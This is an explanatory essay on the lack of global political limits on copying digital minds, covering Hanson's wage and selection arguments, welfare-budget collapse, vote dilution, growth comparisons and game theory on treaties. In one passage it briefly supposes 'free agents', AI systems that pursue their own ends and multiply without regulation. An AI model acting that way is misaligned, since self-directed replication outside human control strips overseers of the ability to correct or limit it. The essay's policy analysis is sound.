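# The Absence of Global Political Limits on the Multiplication of Digital Minds

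## What are digital minds, and why would anyone limit their number?

A digital mind is a computer system that is, or may plausibly be, a mind with interests of its own. One possible kind is the emulation (called an "upload" or "em" in older texts), a computer model of a particular human brain that is detailed enough to behave as that person would. Another is the AI agent, which pursues tasks over many steps with little human direction. Whether any AI agent has interests of its own is an open question. Both kinds are software, so anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run another copy.

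That ease of copying has worried people for decades. A limit on digital minds would be any rule that forbids, caps, taxes or licenses their creation or copying. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson argued that a ban in one country would only cause a delay, because some other country would go ahead unless a world government or strong agreements among many states prevented it. No such government or agreements exist.

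In this literature, a copy is one running instance of a digital mind. To copy an emulation, Hanson writes, a technician would read out the state of one artificial brain and write it into another while the original keeps running. The two minds are identical at first but diverge as their experiences differ. The new mind needs no childhood or professional training. AI agents already work in much the same way. A company trains a model once, at great cost, and can then run as many instances as its chips allow.

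Some philosophers use "digital mind" more narrowly. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin reserve it for conscious individuals, meaning those for which there is something it is like to be them. The wider definition suits a discussion of limits better because lawmakers would have to deal with systems that might be conscious long before anyone could say which of them were.

### What exists now

Nobody has come close to emulating a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation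 would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

To build an emulation, researchers need to record the living brain's activity, slice and image the brain after death to map its wiring (a connectome), and create a computer model that fits both. As of that 2025 survey, no team had simultaneously recorded the individual activity of more than 90% of an animal's neurons, even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses was a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole, and researchers had fully checked the mapping of 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

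Work on fruit flies is much further along. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the HHMI Janelia research campus, Google and partners. Hobbyists soon connected the map to video games, and clips of flies "playing" them spread online. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains why nobody had uploaded a fly. The map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or each cell's electrical properties, so modellers guess or fit those values. The fly in the Beat Saber clip had learned a single track and could not generalise to others.

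In November 2026 Stanford announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, which would be a simulation by the definition that Zanichelli and colleagues use. Stanford will train this AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Much of that data will come from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and cannot pick out single neurons.

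The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) gives estimates of three to eight years for simulating a zebrafish or fruit fly brain and "likely a few decades" for a human one. Those timelines could shorten, since better microscopes and AI tracing have already cut the cost of mapping a neuron from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. But mapping is the easier part of the problem. The State of Brain Emulation Report's *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms, and physical limits on recording inside a large living brain will probably force researchers to extrapolate from partial data.

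AI agents, by contrast, number in the tens of millions. The market researcher IDC put the worldwide number of active agents at 28.6 million in 2025 and expected 79.4 million in 2026, according to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个* (2026). TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives a figure of 4.95 million for China alone in 2026. Both counts are rough and may not measure the same thing. The hardware could support many more agents. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that two years' output of chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models.

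Researchers disagree about whether any of these agents is conscious. Mogensen and colleagues cite a 2023 expert report that found no strong candidate among the systems of the time, and an estimate that year by the philosopher David Chalmers that language models had perhaps a 5–10% chance of being conscious. The systems they assessed are now several generations old. Bostrom and Shulman wrote in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that it was "not obvious" either way. More capable models have not settled the question, because much of the disagreement is about what consciousness requires. Some theories hold that only living tissue can be conscious, which would rule out computers whatever program they run, while others hold that the right computation is enough. In surveys that Mogensen and colleagues cite, only small minorities of philosophers of mind and consciousness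 scientists ruled out machine consciousness.

### The reasons for a limit

Most of the case for a limit does not depend on how that dispute turns out. An employer can have a digital mind draft a contract whether or not it feels anything. The political worries depend on whether the law gives copies votes and benefits, which legislators might do if enough people believed, rightly or wrongly, that the copies were conscious. (Hanson expected many people to believe this of emulations, which would act exactly as if they had feelings.) The worry about suffering does depend on the dispute, because only a conscious being can suffer. A few philosophers hold that an agent without consciousness could still have a welfare that counts morally, but on the usual view the moral worry disappears if the copies are not conscious.

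The first concern in the literature is wages. Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, perhaps even if it had to start out in debt for its own hardware. She reasons the same way about each further copy, until the going rate for contract lawyers falls to the lowest she would accept. A few people like her are enough to cause this. By then, a large share of all contract lawyers are her copies, and many of the others have lost their jobs. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe the end of this process, when pay approaches a machine's subsistence wage. That wage covers only the cost of keeping a copy running, and may be too little to keep a human alive.

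If copies of digital minds can vote, whoever can afford the most hardware can create a majority of voters. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds.

Social safety nets would fail if digital minds could multiply without limit. Suppose a state pays every resident, human or digital, an equal basic income from a fixed budget. Each time the population doubles, the payment halves. It soon falls below what a human needs, though a digital mind might still manage on it. Humans would fare even worse if the state spent the money where it did the most good, because a sum that keeps a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could make a baby every few minutes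 by pouring garden waste into a reactor. They expect societies would soon restrict the rate or go bankrupt.

The moral worry is suffering on an unprecedented scale. Mogensen and colleagues quote a warning by Saad and Bradley that digital suffering could quickly exceed all the suffering of living things in the planet's history. Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely this is, but it is plausible because a firm that starts a million copies for profit may not care about any of them, whereas parents usually care about their children. Bostrom and Shulman point out that requiring every worker's consent would not do much good, because one unusually compliant individual could be copied into an enormous exploited workforce. Owners would also have reason to delete each copy as soon as a better version came out, so a great many copies would have very short lives.

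Another worry is that copying could displace what people value, because it favors minds that copy themselves readily and work for little. These minds become most of the population, and they pass on their values far more exactly than parents do. Hanson expects investors to speed this up by lending to the people with the most extreme and pliable values. Over many rounds of copying, comforts and leisure survive only to the extent that they pay for themselves, and raising children rarely does. In Bostrom and Shulman's political version of the worry, the values of governments and electorates lose out to "whatever is most reproductively fit in the very short run". This worry is the most speculative, since it assumes that the selection runs for a long time and that nobody interferes.

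Hanson, who set out much of this argument, expected total wealth to rise and thought that politicians under pressure would do better to tax copies and compensate the losers than to impose a ban.

### Four things a limit could target

People who call for limits want to limit different things. Some want to prevent the creation of the first digital mind. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. If it held, a ban on creation would resolve every worry about the kind of mind it covered. But it could prevent little once the first such mind existed as a file and the file had leaked. It is already too late to prevent the creation of AI agents considered simply as cheap labour.

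A rule on copying would allow digital minds to exist but regulate the creation of each new instance. Hanson's tax is one version. Shulman and Bostrom suggest another, in which anyone who wants to make a copy must first post a bond large enough to meet the copy's needs. Neither rule caps the total number of copies. A rich enough owner could post a billion bonds, so a government that cared about the total would need a quota, a way to count digital minds, and someone to issue permits.

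Rules on treatment govern what happens to digital minds without directly limiting their number. They might require consent to work or a decent standard of living. Some would still reduce the number, since owners would make fewer copies if they had to look after each one properly. Others would remove the reason for worrying about the number. For example, Shulman and Bostrom mention the possibility that people who duplicate themselves must share their voting power with their copies, so nobody could win an election by copying themselves.

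A country could adopt that voting rule by itself, because each state decides who votes in its elections. Wages are harder to protect, because a copy can draft contracts from a data centre abroad.

### Why states must consent

If its own government is unwilling to act, reaching that data centre requires international law, which works mainly by consent. A treaty binds the states that join it, and under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it creates no obligations for other states without their consent. Customary law can bind a state that never signed anything, but it forms only when states generally follow a settled practice in the belief that the law requires it, and they have no such practice on digital minds. A state that persistently objects while a custom is forming can also usually stay outside it.

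No world legislature exists to fill the gap. Every member of the United Nations has a vote in the General Assembly, but on matters outside the organisation's own running, such as its budget, the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations. (The Security Council can issue binding orders when it finds a threat to peace, a power that states accepted when they joined.)

Supranational bodies, whose rules bind their member states directly, are the closest thing to a legislature above the state. The European Union is the main example. Its regulations take effect in every member country without a national statute, even those whose governments voted against them. But the Union's authority rests on treaties its members chose to sign, and a member can leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. If the Union capped the copying of digital minds, the cap would be law in its 27 member countries, but governments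 elsewhere could ignore it.

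## How fast could digital minds multiply if nothing stopped them?

Without a cap, the number of digital minds would depend on how fast factories could build computers and whether anyone would pay to run minds on them. Hanson expected many people to pay, because the first copies would earn far more than they cost.

### When a copy is worth making

Hanson's emulated contract lawyer agrees to another copy as long as

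expected pay > running cost + the least the copy will accept.

The running cost includes repayments on any loan for the hardware, and the last term is whatever the copy would want beyond that to be glad it existed. The original might also accept a lower figure if she would enjoy the company of copies, or require a higher one if she dreaded the competition.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, a copy costs $4,000 a year to run, and the most willing lawyers would accept $1,000 beyond that. The first copy earns $95,000 more than it needs, so finding a lender is easy. Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their pay a little, but another copy is worth making as long as pay stays above $5,000. Lawyers who would never work for so little can't prevent the fall by refusing to copy themselves, since clients will hire someone cheaper.

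The number of copies needed to bring pay down to $5,000, a twentieth of the old salary, depends on how sharply pay falls as the number of workers, N, rises. If pay varies as 1/N, clients spend the same total on contract law however many lawyers there are, and N must rise 20-fold. If pay varies as 1/√N, N must rise 400-fold, and clients then spend 20 times as much in total. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses a standard production function in which labour's share of output is a quarter. With capital and technology held fixed, pay then varies as 1/N^0.75, and N must rise 54-fold. None of these increases is large for software, since a 20-fold rise takes between four and five doublings and a 400-fold rise takes fewer than nine.

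The argument requires several lawyers willing to copy themselves. A lone one could act as a monopolist. Because each extra copy would cut the earnings of all her others, she would stop copying well before earnings fell to $5,000. Hanson expects some families of copies to centralise their decisions for this reason, much as a software company charges more for a program than it costs to duplicate. But a second willing lawyer can undercut the first, and with enough of them, no agreement to limit copying would last.

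The rule is simpler for AI agents because nobody asks them what pay they would accept. The last term is therefore zero, and the owner only compares pay with running cost. A developer whose model is much better than its rivals' can keep prices up for a while, as the lone lawyer could, but competing models, especially those anyone can download, push prices back towards cost.

Hanson expected the fall in pay to take some time. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so he thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers. Copies of the same emulation would also think alike, which would be a handicap in creative trades. And people learn most of a job from their co-workers, so employers can absorb only a limited number of newcomers at once. If no emulation knew a trade, investors would lend one the money to learn it, then copy the trained emulation.

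### How selection favours the willing

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 contract lawyers who can copy themselves, ten will accept $5,000, and the other 990 stop copying themselves once pay drops below $50,000. If pay varies as 1/N, where N is the number of lawyers, and reaches $50,000 when there are 2,000 of them, it reaches $5,000 when there are 20,000. Only the ten and their copies multiply between those two points, so at least 18,000 of the 20,000 lawyers, or 90%, descend from 1% of the original group. If pay varies as 1/√N, the share is at least 99%. Both figures assume that nobody quits. In practice the reluctant lawyers would leave, which would raise the share further.

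Hanson describes two points at which copying might stop. At the first, a limit set by values, almost no capable emulation thinks a copy is worth making at the going wage. At the second, subsistence, any lower standard of living would make workers so much less productive that they could not earn enough to pay for it. He thinks copying would stop at the first limit if people's values stayed as they are, since few people who would make productive emulations would work for bare subsistence. But each round of copying multiplies the emulations that mind low pay least, so the limit set by values keeps moving down towards subsistence.

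Over many rounds, Hanson expects selection to favour lineages that earn the best long-term return on everything they buy, including new skills and rest as well as new copies. These need not be the lineages keenest to copy themselves. An emulation who makes copies just because she likes having them around will become more numerous for a time, then run short of money.

Attitudes to death would change too. A copy might have a small chance of making a large profit but lose its hardware if the venture fails. Some people would refuse to make such a copy because they would see its likely end as death. Others would regard that end as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, and Hanson expects them to prevail.

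### What happens to a safety net

An equal basic income shrinks even in a growing economy if digital minds multiply faster than output does. Suppose a state funds one with a fixed fraction of national output, and most of its residents are already digital. If the digital population doubles every month and the economy doubles every year, after twelve months there are 4,096 times as many digital minds but only twice as much to share. Each resident's payment falls about 2,000-fold, for example from $10,000 a year to about $5.

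If digital residents start as a tiny minority, the payment collapses with little warning. A country of 10 million humans and 1,000 copies, with the same growth rates and $10,000 payment, would have 4 million copies a year later, and economic growth would have raised the payment to about $14,000. Six months after that, the payment would be down to about $1,000. A legislature that waited for it to fall would have only a few months to act. At this pace, a budget ten times as large would postpone the same outcome by less than four months. Shulman and Bostrom call the claims of such a population on public funds "effectively insatiable".

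Copies could not double monthly for long while the economy grew so much more slowly, because someone has to pay for the hardware. Suppose that country's output begins at $50,000 per human and each copy costs $4,000 a year to run. By the nineteenth month, running the copies would cost more than the country's entire output. The doubling would have to stop by then unless hardware became much cheaper, but the payment would already have fallen by more than 90%.

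The growth model in Hanson's paper on machine intelligence shows a milder version of the same squeeze. He assumes that computer prices halve every two years. Once computers are cheap enough to do any human job, investors fund machine workers until a worker earns no more than the same computer would earn in other uses. Wages then fall with computer prices. Total output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years, but the number of minds doubles about every ten months, so output per mind halves every two years. If a fixed share of output were divided equally among all minds, each mind's payment would shrink by about 30% a year, or 97% over a decade.

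In this model, people who own capital do well because they hold a share of an economy that grows ten times as fast as before. People who have only their wages and the payment lose out.

### How many minds forecasters expect

Hanson's argument is about what would happen if copies were worth making. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, uses two methods to address the separate question of how many copies people will want, and what for. Shiller counts a system as a digital mind if it shows enough of certain outward traits, such as lasting goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn, whether or not it is conscious.

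The first method starts from demand. Shiller lists possible products, including virtual friends, robot pets, game characters and AI employees, then guesses how many customers each might have and how fast they would adopt it. The second method, which starts from supply, takes a projection of the computing power of all the world's AI chips, assumes that a small fraction goes to digital minds, and divides that fraction by the computing power one mind needs.

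| Year | Demand, median | Demand, high (97.5th percentile) | Supply, moderate | Supply, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 14 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion | 284 billion |

The moderate supply estimate assumes that digital minds use 0.01% of the world's AI computing power, and the optimistic one assumes 0.1% of a larger total. Shiller concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Those figures are higher than the median demand estimates, which reach the hundreds of millions only around 2035. The uncertainty is enormous, although the high column overstates it somewhat because it adds up the high figures for every product, as though all of them would succeed at once.

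Shiller concludes that demand will limit the number of digital minds more than computing power will. A virtual friend might be active for six hours a week, and a person wants only so many friends, so the market for companions grows roughly with the human population. Demand for research and much office work has no such limit. But companies might do that work with plain software tools instead of digital minds, partly because they don't want to sell a product that looks like a slave.

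Whether computing power will be plentiful depends heavily on how much a mind needs. The supply figures in the table assume that a digital mind needs about as much as Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. If it needed as much as a human brain, which Shiller puts at 10^15 operations per second, the moderate figure for 2050 would drop from 2.3 billion minds to about 3 million. Hardware could therefore seriously limit the number of emulations even if it doesn't seriously limit the number of virtual friends.

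The demand method also leaves out minds that make copies of themselves. Shiller notes that "free agents", AI systems that pursue their own ends without an assigned job, might reproduce and become very numerous if no regulation stopped them. This resembles Hanson's case, in which copies earn money and can pay for more copies. Shiller's demand figures are better read as a forecast of what customers will buy.

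*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025, and they expected much faster growth. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers and other academics. The survey used "digital mind" in the narrow sense, for conscious systems only, and told participants to consider only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare (for being better or worse off).

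Caviola and Saad asked participants to assume that somebody creates the first digital mind by 2040, using machine learning, though the participants' median probability for a digital mind of any kind by that date was 40%. They then asked how many years it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. The median answers were one year for 1,000 humans, two for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. A minority expected much slower growth, and the mean answer for a billion humans was 89 years, even without those who answered "never".

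One reason participants gave for fast growth was that training a model takes much more computing power than running it. Whoever trains the first digital mind will probably own enough chips to run thousands or millions of copies straight away. AI companies can already put large numbers of agents to work at short notice. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, their combined running time was about a century.

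The survey's medians probably lean towards fast growth. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital-minds research groups and their own contacts, and most participants had some connection to communities that take digital minds seriously, such as effective altruism and AI safety. Caviola and Saad warn that this may have skewed the forecasts. The assumption that someone has built a digital mind by 2040 also favours fast growth, since it probably means that such minds are fairly easy to build.

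The answer for a trillion humans is hard to reconcile with Shiller's hardware projections. One participant estimated that a trillion minds, each using as much computing power as a brain, would need 10^27 operations per second. That is about 30 times Shiller's moderate projection for all the world's AI chips in 2050, and a third of the most optimistic one. The two could be consistent if digital minds needed much less computing power than a brain, or if AI sped up chip design, which Shiller's projections leave out.

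### Could the economy keep up?

Hanson (2012) also made a bolder claim in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, that the whole economy could double every month or faster once factories can produce substitutes for workers. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* uses one month as a working estimate. He had two main reasons. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days, so manufacturing equipment might be able to copy itself within weeks or months. And if growth speeds up in the next era by about the same factor as it did from farming to industry, output would double every week to every month.

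On the economics site Econlib, Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan called this the book's "single craziest claim". Caplan expected hundreds of bottlenecks. Zoning rules alone might hold up construction, and even the most welcoming government regulates, especially when a technology threatens people in power. Natural resources and good sites are scarce. If emulations were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. Caplan would have been amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

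Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people could have made the same objection before farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people overcame them, and his book is mainly about what happens once such obstacles are overcome. He added that governments would have a strong motive to remove obstacles if doing so might let a city or nation dominate the world. Caplan responded, also on Econlib (2016), that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes run into more obstacles. He put the chance that emulations would lead to monthly doubling at one in a million at most.

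Some of this dispute is about what Hanson was trying to predict. In the 2012 talk, four years before Caplan's review, he said that he was analysing a competitive world with little regulation because economists use that as their "standard reference point" for judging possible interventions. He did not say that there would or should be no regulation. This answers Caplan's point about zoning, since anyone judging what a rule would achieve has to start from a world without it. It does not answer the point about physical bottlenecks, because ore, electricity and suitable land would be scarce with or without regulators.

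More recent work gives Caplan some support. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) compares production to a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but humans still have to decide which ones to invert. Growth speeds up sharply only once machines can do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build this idea into a model of the American economy, although they describe their numbers as preliminary. Weak links could also protect some human wages. In Hanson's own model, if customers insist on humans for certain services, pay for those services rises with total output.

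On this evidence, a world economy that doubles every month looks very unlikely, at least while important tasks still need people. But wages in a single trade could collapse even without such rapid growth. IDC's rough figures for active AI agents in 2025 and 2026 imply that their number doubles about every eight months. If agents could do a contract lawyer's whole job and their numbers in that trade grew at the same pace, they would increase 20-fold in about three years and 400-fold in about six. Slow growth in the rest of the economy would not protect the lawyers' wages, and it would leave the state with less money to support them.

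## Why might one country's limits fail?

Hanson expected voters to react badly to emulations that competed for their jobs, and he thought governments might restrict or forbid copying. But in 1994 he argued that a ban in one country would only delay the change, and that even a world government might miss people who used cryptography to hide their copying. In his 2012 talk, he said only "very draconian intervention globally" could stop wages from falling.

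He did not explain why a country couldn't keep its ban while other countries copied digital minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already given an explanation in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004).

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom shared the worry that competition among copied minds could displace what people value. In the extreme case, the winners are not even conscious. A government could use taxes or bans to prevent this at home, but Bostrom thought that would not be enough:

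1. A country that restrains its digital minds gives up some productivity.
2. Countries without such restraint grow faster and eventually dwarf it.
3. Selection among minds has stopped inside the restrained country, but selection among countries takes its place, and the permissive ones win.
4. Only a singleton can therefore hold the line for good.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of the world it governs. A world government would be one kind of singleton.

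### What restraint costs

How much a country gives up by limiting digital minds depends on what the limit forbids. A country that caps the number of digital contract lawyers to protect human ones has to give up cheap contract law, because that is what would put the human lawyers out of work. But a country that wants to avoid creating minds that can suffer might get the same work from software that has no interests of its own.

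In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban on the creation of digital minds?*, from Meditations on Digital Minds, Saad argues that AI designs could last without features that count as evidence that a system matters morally, such as a body or the ability to keep learning after training. Even slightly worse designs could last, he argues, because developers never search every possible design and switching is expensive once an industry has built itself around one. Designs without these features might also be just as good. An external memory, for example, might replace some of what continual learning adds. Saad compares the choice to one between two cements for a skyscraper, where the faster-setting cement saves no time if the builders are waiting for city inspectors anyway.

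This shows only that restraint might not require developers to give up much. Nobody knows yet whether the most capable systems will need the features that Saad wants developers to avoid.

Countries also keep some harmful rules for decades. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer, causing more pollution and illness. Assadi gives two reasons why this tolerance for harmful rules may be temporary. People now live far above subsistence, so they can withstand some inefficiency. Technology also changes so fast that competition has little time to eliminate practices that are a disadvantage at any one stage.

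### How quickly a permissive country could overtake

Suppose that a country with 1% of the world economy allows unlimited copying and doubles its output every year. The other 99% of the world keeps a strict limit and doubles every 15 years, the rate Hanson gave in 2012 for today's economy. After t years the two economies have sizes 1 × 2^t and 99 × 2^(t/15). They are equal when

2^(14t/15) = 99, so t = (15/14) × log₂ 99 ≈ 7.1 years.

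After ten years the permissive country produces 87% of the world's output, and after 15 years more than 99%. The result depends far more on the growth rates than on the country's initial size:

| Change to the example | Years until the permissive country overtakes |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1 |
| It starts with 0.1% of the world economy | 10.7 |
| A trade embargo destroys two-thirds of its output at the start | 8.8 |
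| A trade embargo slows its growth to a doubling every two years | 15 |
| Its economy doubles every five years | 50 |
| Its economy doubles every ten years | 199 |
| It grows 1.3 percentage points a year faster than the rest | More than 350 |
| It runs out of chips after three years, then grows like the rest | Never |

Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) describes an estimate by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues that AI will add 1.3 percentage points to yearly growth in the United States. If unlimited copying added no more than that, countries that limit copying would have centuries to respond.

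Yearly doubling is a much bolder assumption, though it has some support. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the research group Forethought estimates that once AI can do all human work, machines and factories could double in number about every year. Forethought calls its conclusions tentative and acknowledges that most economists expect no great acceleration. The bottlenecks that Caplan and Jones describe also make slower growth more likely. The seven-year figure is therefore best read as what would happen if Hanson were roughly right about growth.

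Britain's industrial revolution is the nearest precedent for one country outgrowing others. Assadi estimates that Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15%, while Forethought estimates that it rose eightfold. Either increase was enough to make Britain a leading power, but 15% is far below half of world output. Forethought thinks the strongest reason to doubt that a leader could outgrow everyone else is that other countries would copy its technology, since imitating a technology is easier than inventing it. Countries that limit digital minds could do some of this copying without breaking their own rules. For example, they could buy or imitate a robot designed by digital engineers abroad and still refuse to run digital engineers themselves.

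Trade also gives the countries that limit digital minds some leverage over a country that doesn't. A country with 1% of the world economy has few factories, so its digital engineers would need to use factories abroad. Forethought describes a similar case, in which American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to build robots with existing German machines. The countries with limits could refuse such deals, but each factory owner would lose money by refusing. An embargo would also require many countries to agree, and each would have a reason to break the agreement.

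As the table shows, a single shock to the permissive country's output, even a severe one, delays it by less than two years, so an embargo has to keep growth down year after year. Chips are the obvious thing to embargo, because their supply chain runs through many countries and none could quickly replace the rest. If the permissive country's chips ran out after three years, it would stay at about 7% of the world economy. This assumes that states could agree to use chips in this way. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks that even a small nation with a long enough head start could easily outgrow everyone else, unless it faced a military attack or a very strong embargo.

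The permissive country might also stop on its own. If copying caused mass unemployment and ruined the safety net there first, voters might demand a limit. In the earlier example, a basic income fell from $10,000 to about $1,000 in 18 months. By then, an economy doubling every year would have nearly tripled, but the country would still produce less than 3% of the world's output. However, a dictatorship could ignore the unemployed, and a government that taxed the owners of the copies might keep most people content.

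### What happens to a country that falls behind

A country can keep its limit after being overtaken. In the example, the restrained countries are twice as rich after 15 years as at the start. Bostrom's selection among countries works only if the permissive country conquers the restrained ones or tempts them into giving up their limits.

Assadi cites the spread of farming as a precedent. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers. But the same area of land could support more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, and hardly anyone would have chosen the result.

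Weapons can make up for a small economy, though. North Korea's output is about a twentieth of South Korea's, but its political influence is far more than a twentieth, because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. A country that limits the copying of digital minds might keep its rules for a long time if it had a similar deterrent.

One country's limits would cover a shrinking part of the world. They might still satisfy people who only want to protect their own elections or way of life, but not anyone worried about total digital suffering, because after ten years 87% of the world economy would lie outside the limits.

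### Two games

Whether countries could agree on a limit depends partly on what each would do if it trusted the others. Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose between restraint and unlimited copying. In the tables below, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 its worst, with A's ranking given first. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B copies freely |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
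| A copies freely | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Country A does better by copying digital minds whether or not country B does. The same is true of B, so both copy and get their third-best outcome, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Trust makes this worse, because a country that expects its rival to hold back can get its best outcome by copying.

In an assurance game, each country's first choice is mutual restraint:

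| | B restrains | B copies freely |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A copies freely | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither country now wants to copy if the other restrains itself, but either may do so out of fear that the other will copy. If the numbers show the size of the benefits and not just their order, A should restrain itself when it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If being the only restrained country were disastrous, with a value of −7 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 90% sure that B would restrain itself.

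A government faces a prisoner's dilemma if it would rather copy digital minds alone than have every country show restraint, and an assurance game if it prefers shared restraint. Rapid growth makes copying alone more attractive, especially to rulers who want to dominate the world. If copying raises growth by only a percentage point or two, unemployment and unrest at home could easily outweigh the gain, and the assurance game is the better description. The preference also depends on who decides, because a ruling group that owned the data centres could profit while most citizens lost out.

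Some governments already talk about AI as a race. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising nations pulled ahead of the rest, and says that the Trump administration is laying the groundwork for American "dominance" through innovation, infrastructure and deregulation. This framing fits the prisoner's dilemma better than the assurance game. But the document covers AI in general, and a government that wants to lead in AI might still accept a limit on minds that could claim votes or benefits.

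Countries in a prisoner's dilemma can still cooperate if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each threatens to copy digital minds forever once the other breaks the agreement. With the numbers in the first table, this threat deters cheating if both countries value next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's. If cheating stays hidden for two years, they must value next year's benefits at least 71% as much. A country that could outgrow the other before it responded would have little to fear from the threat.

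Assadi discusses two obstacles that can stop even rational governments from reaching a deal that would benefit them all. The first is private information. The United States, for instance, might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive an attack without revealing how to destroy them. The second is that governments cannot guarantee they will keep to a deal later. If two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war and divide the disputed resources accordingly, the stronger country may then use its larger share to demand more. A treaty that left one country with slightly more digital workers than the rest would carry the same risk.

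Technology might help with both problems. Governments could put large sums in escrow and forfeit them if they cheated, or jointly build machines to enforce a treaty. But Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote nuclear inspection software that looked legitimate but contained a hidden flaw. The winning program let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

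Agreement is harder when more countries are involved. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99% chance of keeping to a limit, the chance that all of them would do so would be only 14%. In practice far fewer countries matter, because most could not get enough chips to copy minds on a large scale.

### When competition would not decide

Assadi calls it an "evolutionary future" when competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Three things could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among states, or defences so good that a country could ignore its rivals.

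The possibility that states could coordinate challenges Bostrom's conclusion that only a singleton would work. Assadi borrows an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing without outside enforcement by limiting the number of licences, drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving along one spot each day. Each fisher had a reason to watch the others and could easily see a boat in the wrong place. It would be much harder to see how many digital minds a data centre was running.

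Some of this disagreement is about words, because a treaty that every country obeyed, with penalties none could escape, would have the same effect as a singleton on this one matter. Hanson had already named strong agreements among states as an alternative to a world government.

Assadi gives the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as an example of strong defence. Hunter-gatherers there kept their way of life partly because farming peoples did not have ships that could reach them. In the distant future, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies out of each other's reach, which might protect societies in a similar way. A society that expected this protection could compete hard until then and live as it liked afterwards.

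But strong defences would also protect countries that let digital minds be copied without limit. If nobody could invade or coerce such a country, nobody could make it stop. Strong defences therefore help a country keep its own limit but make a global limit harder to impose.

Assadi combines the three possibilities into a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others).

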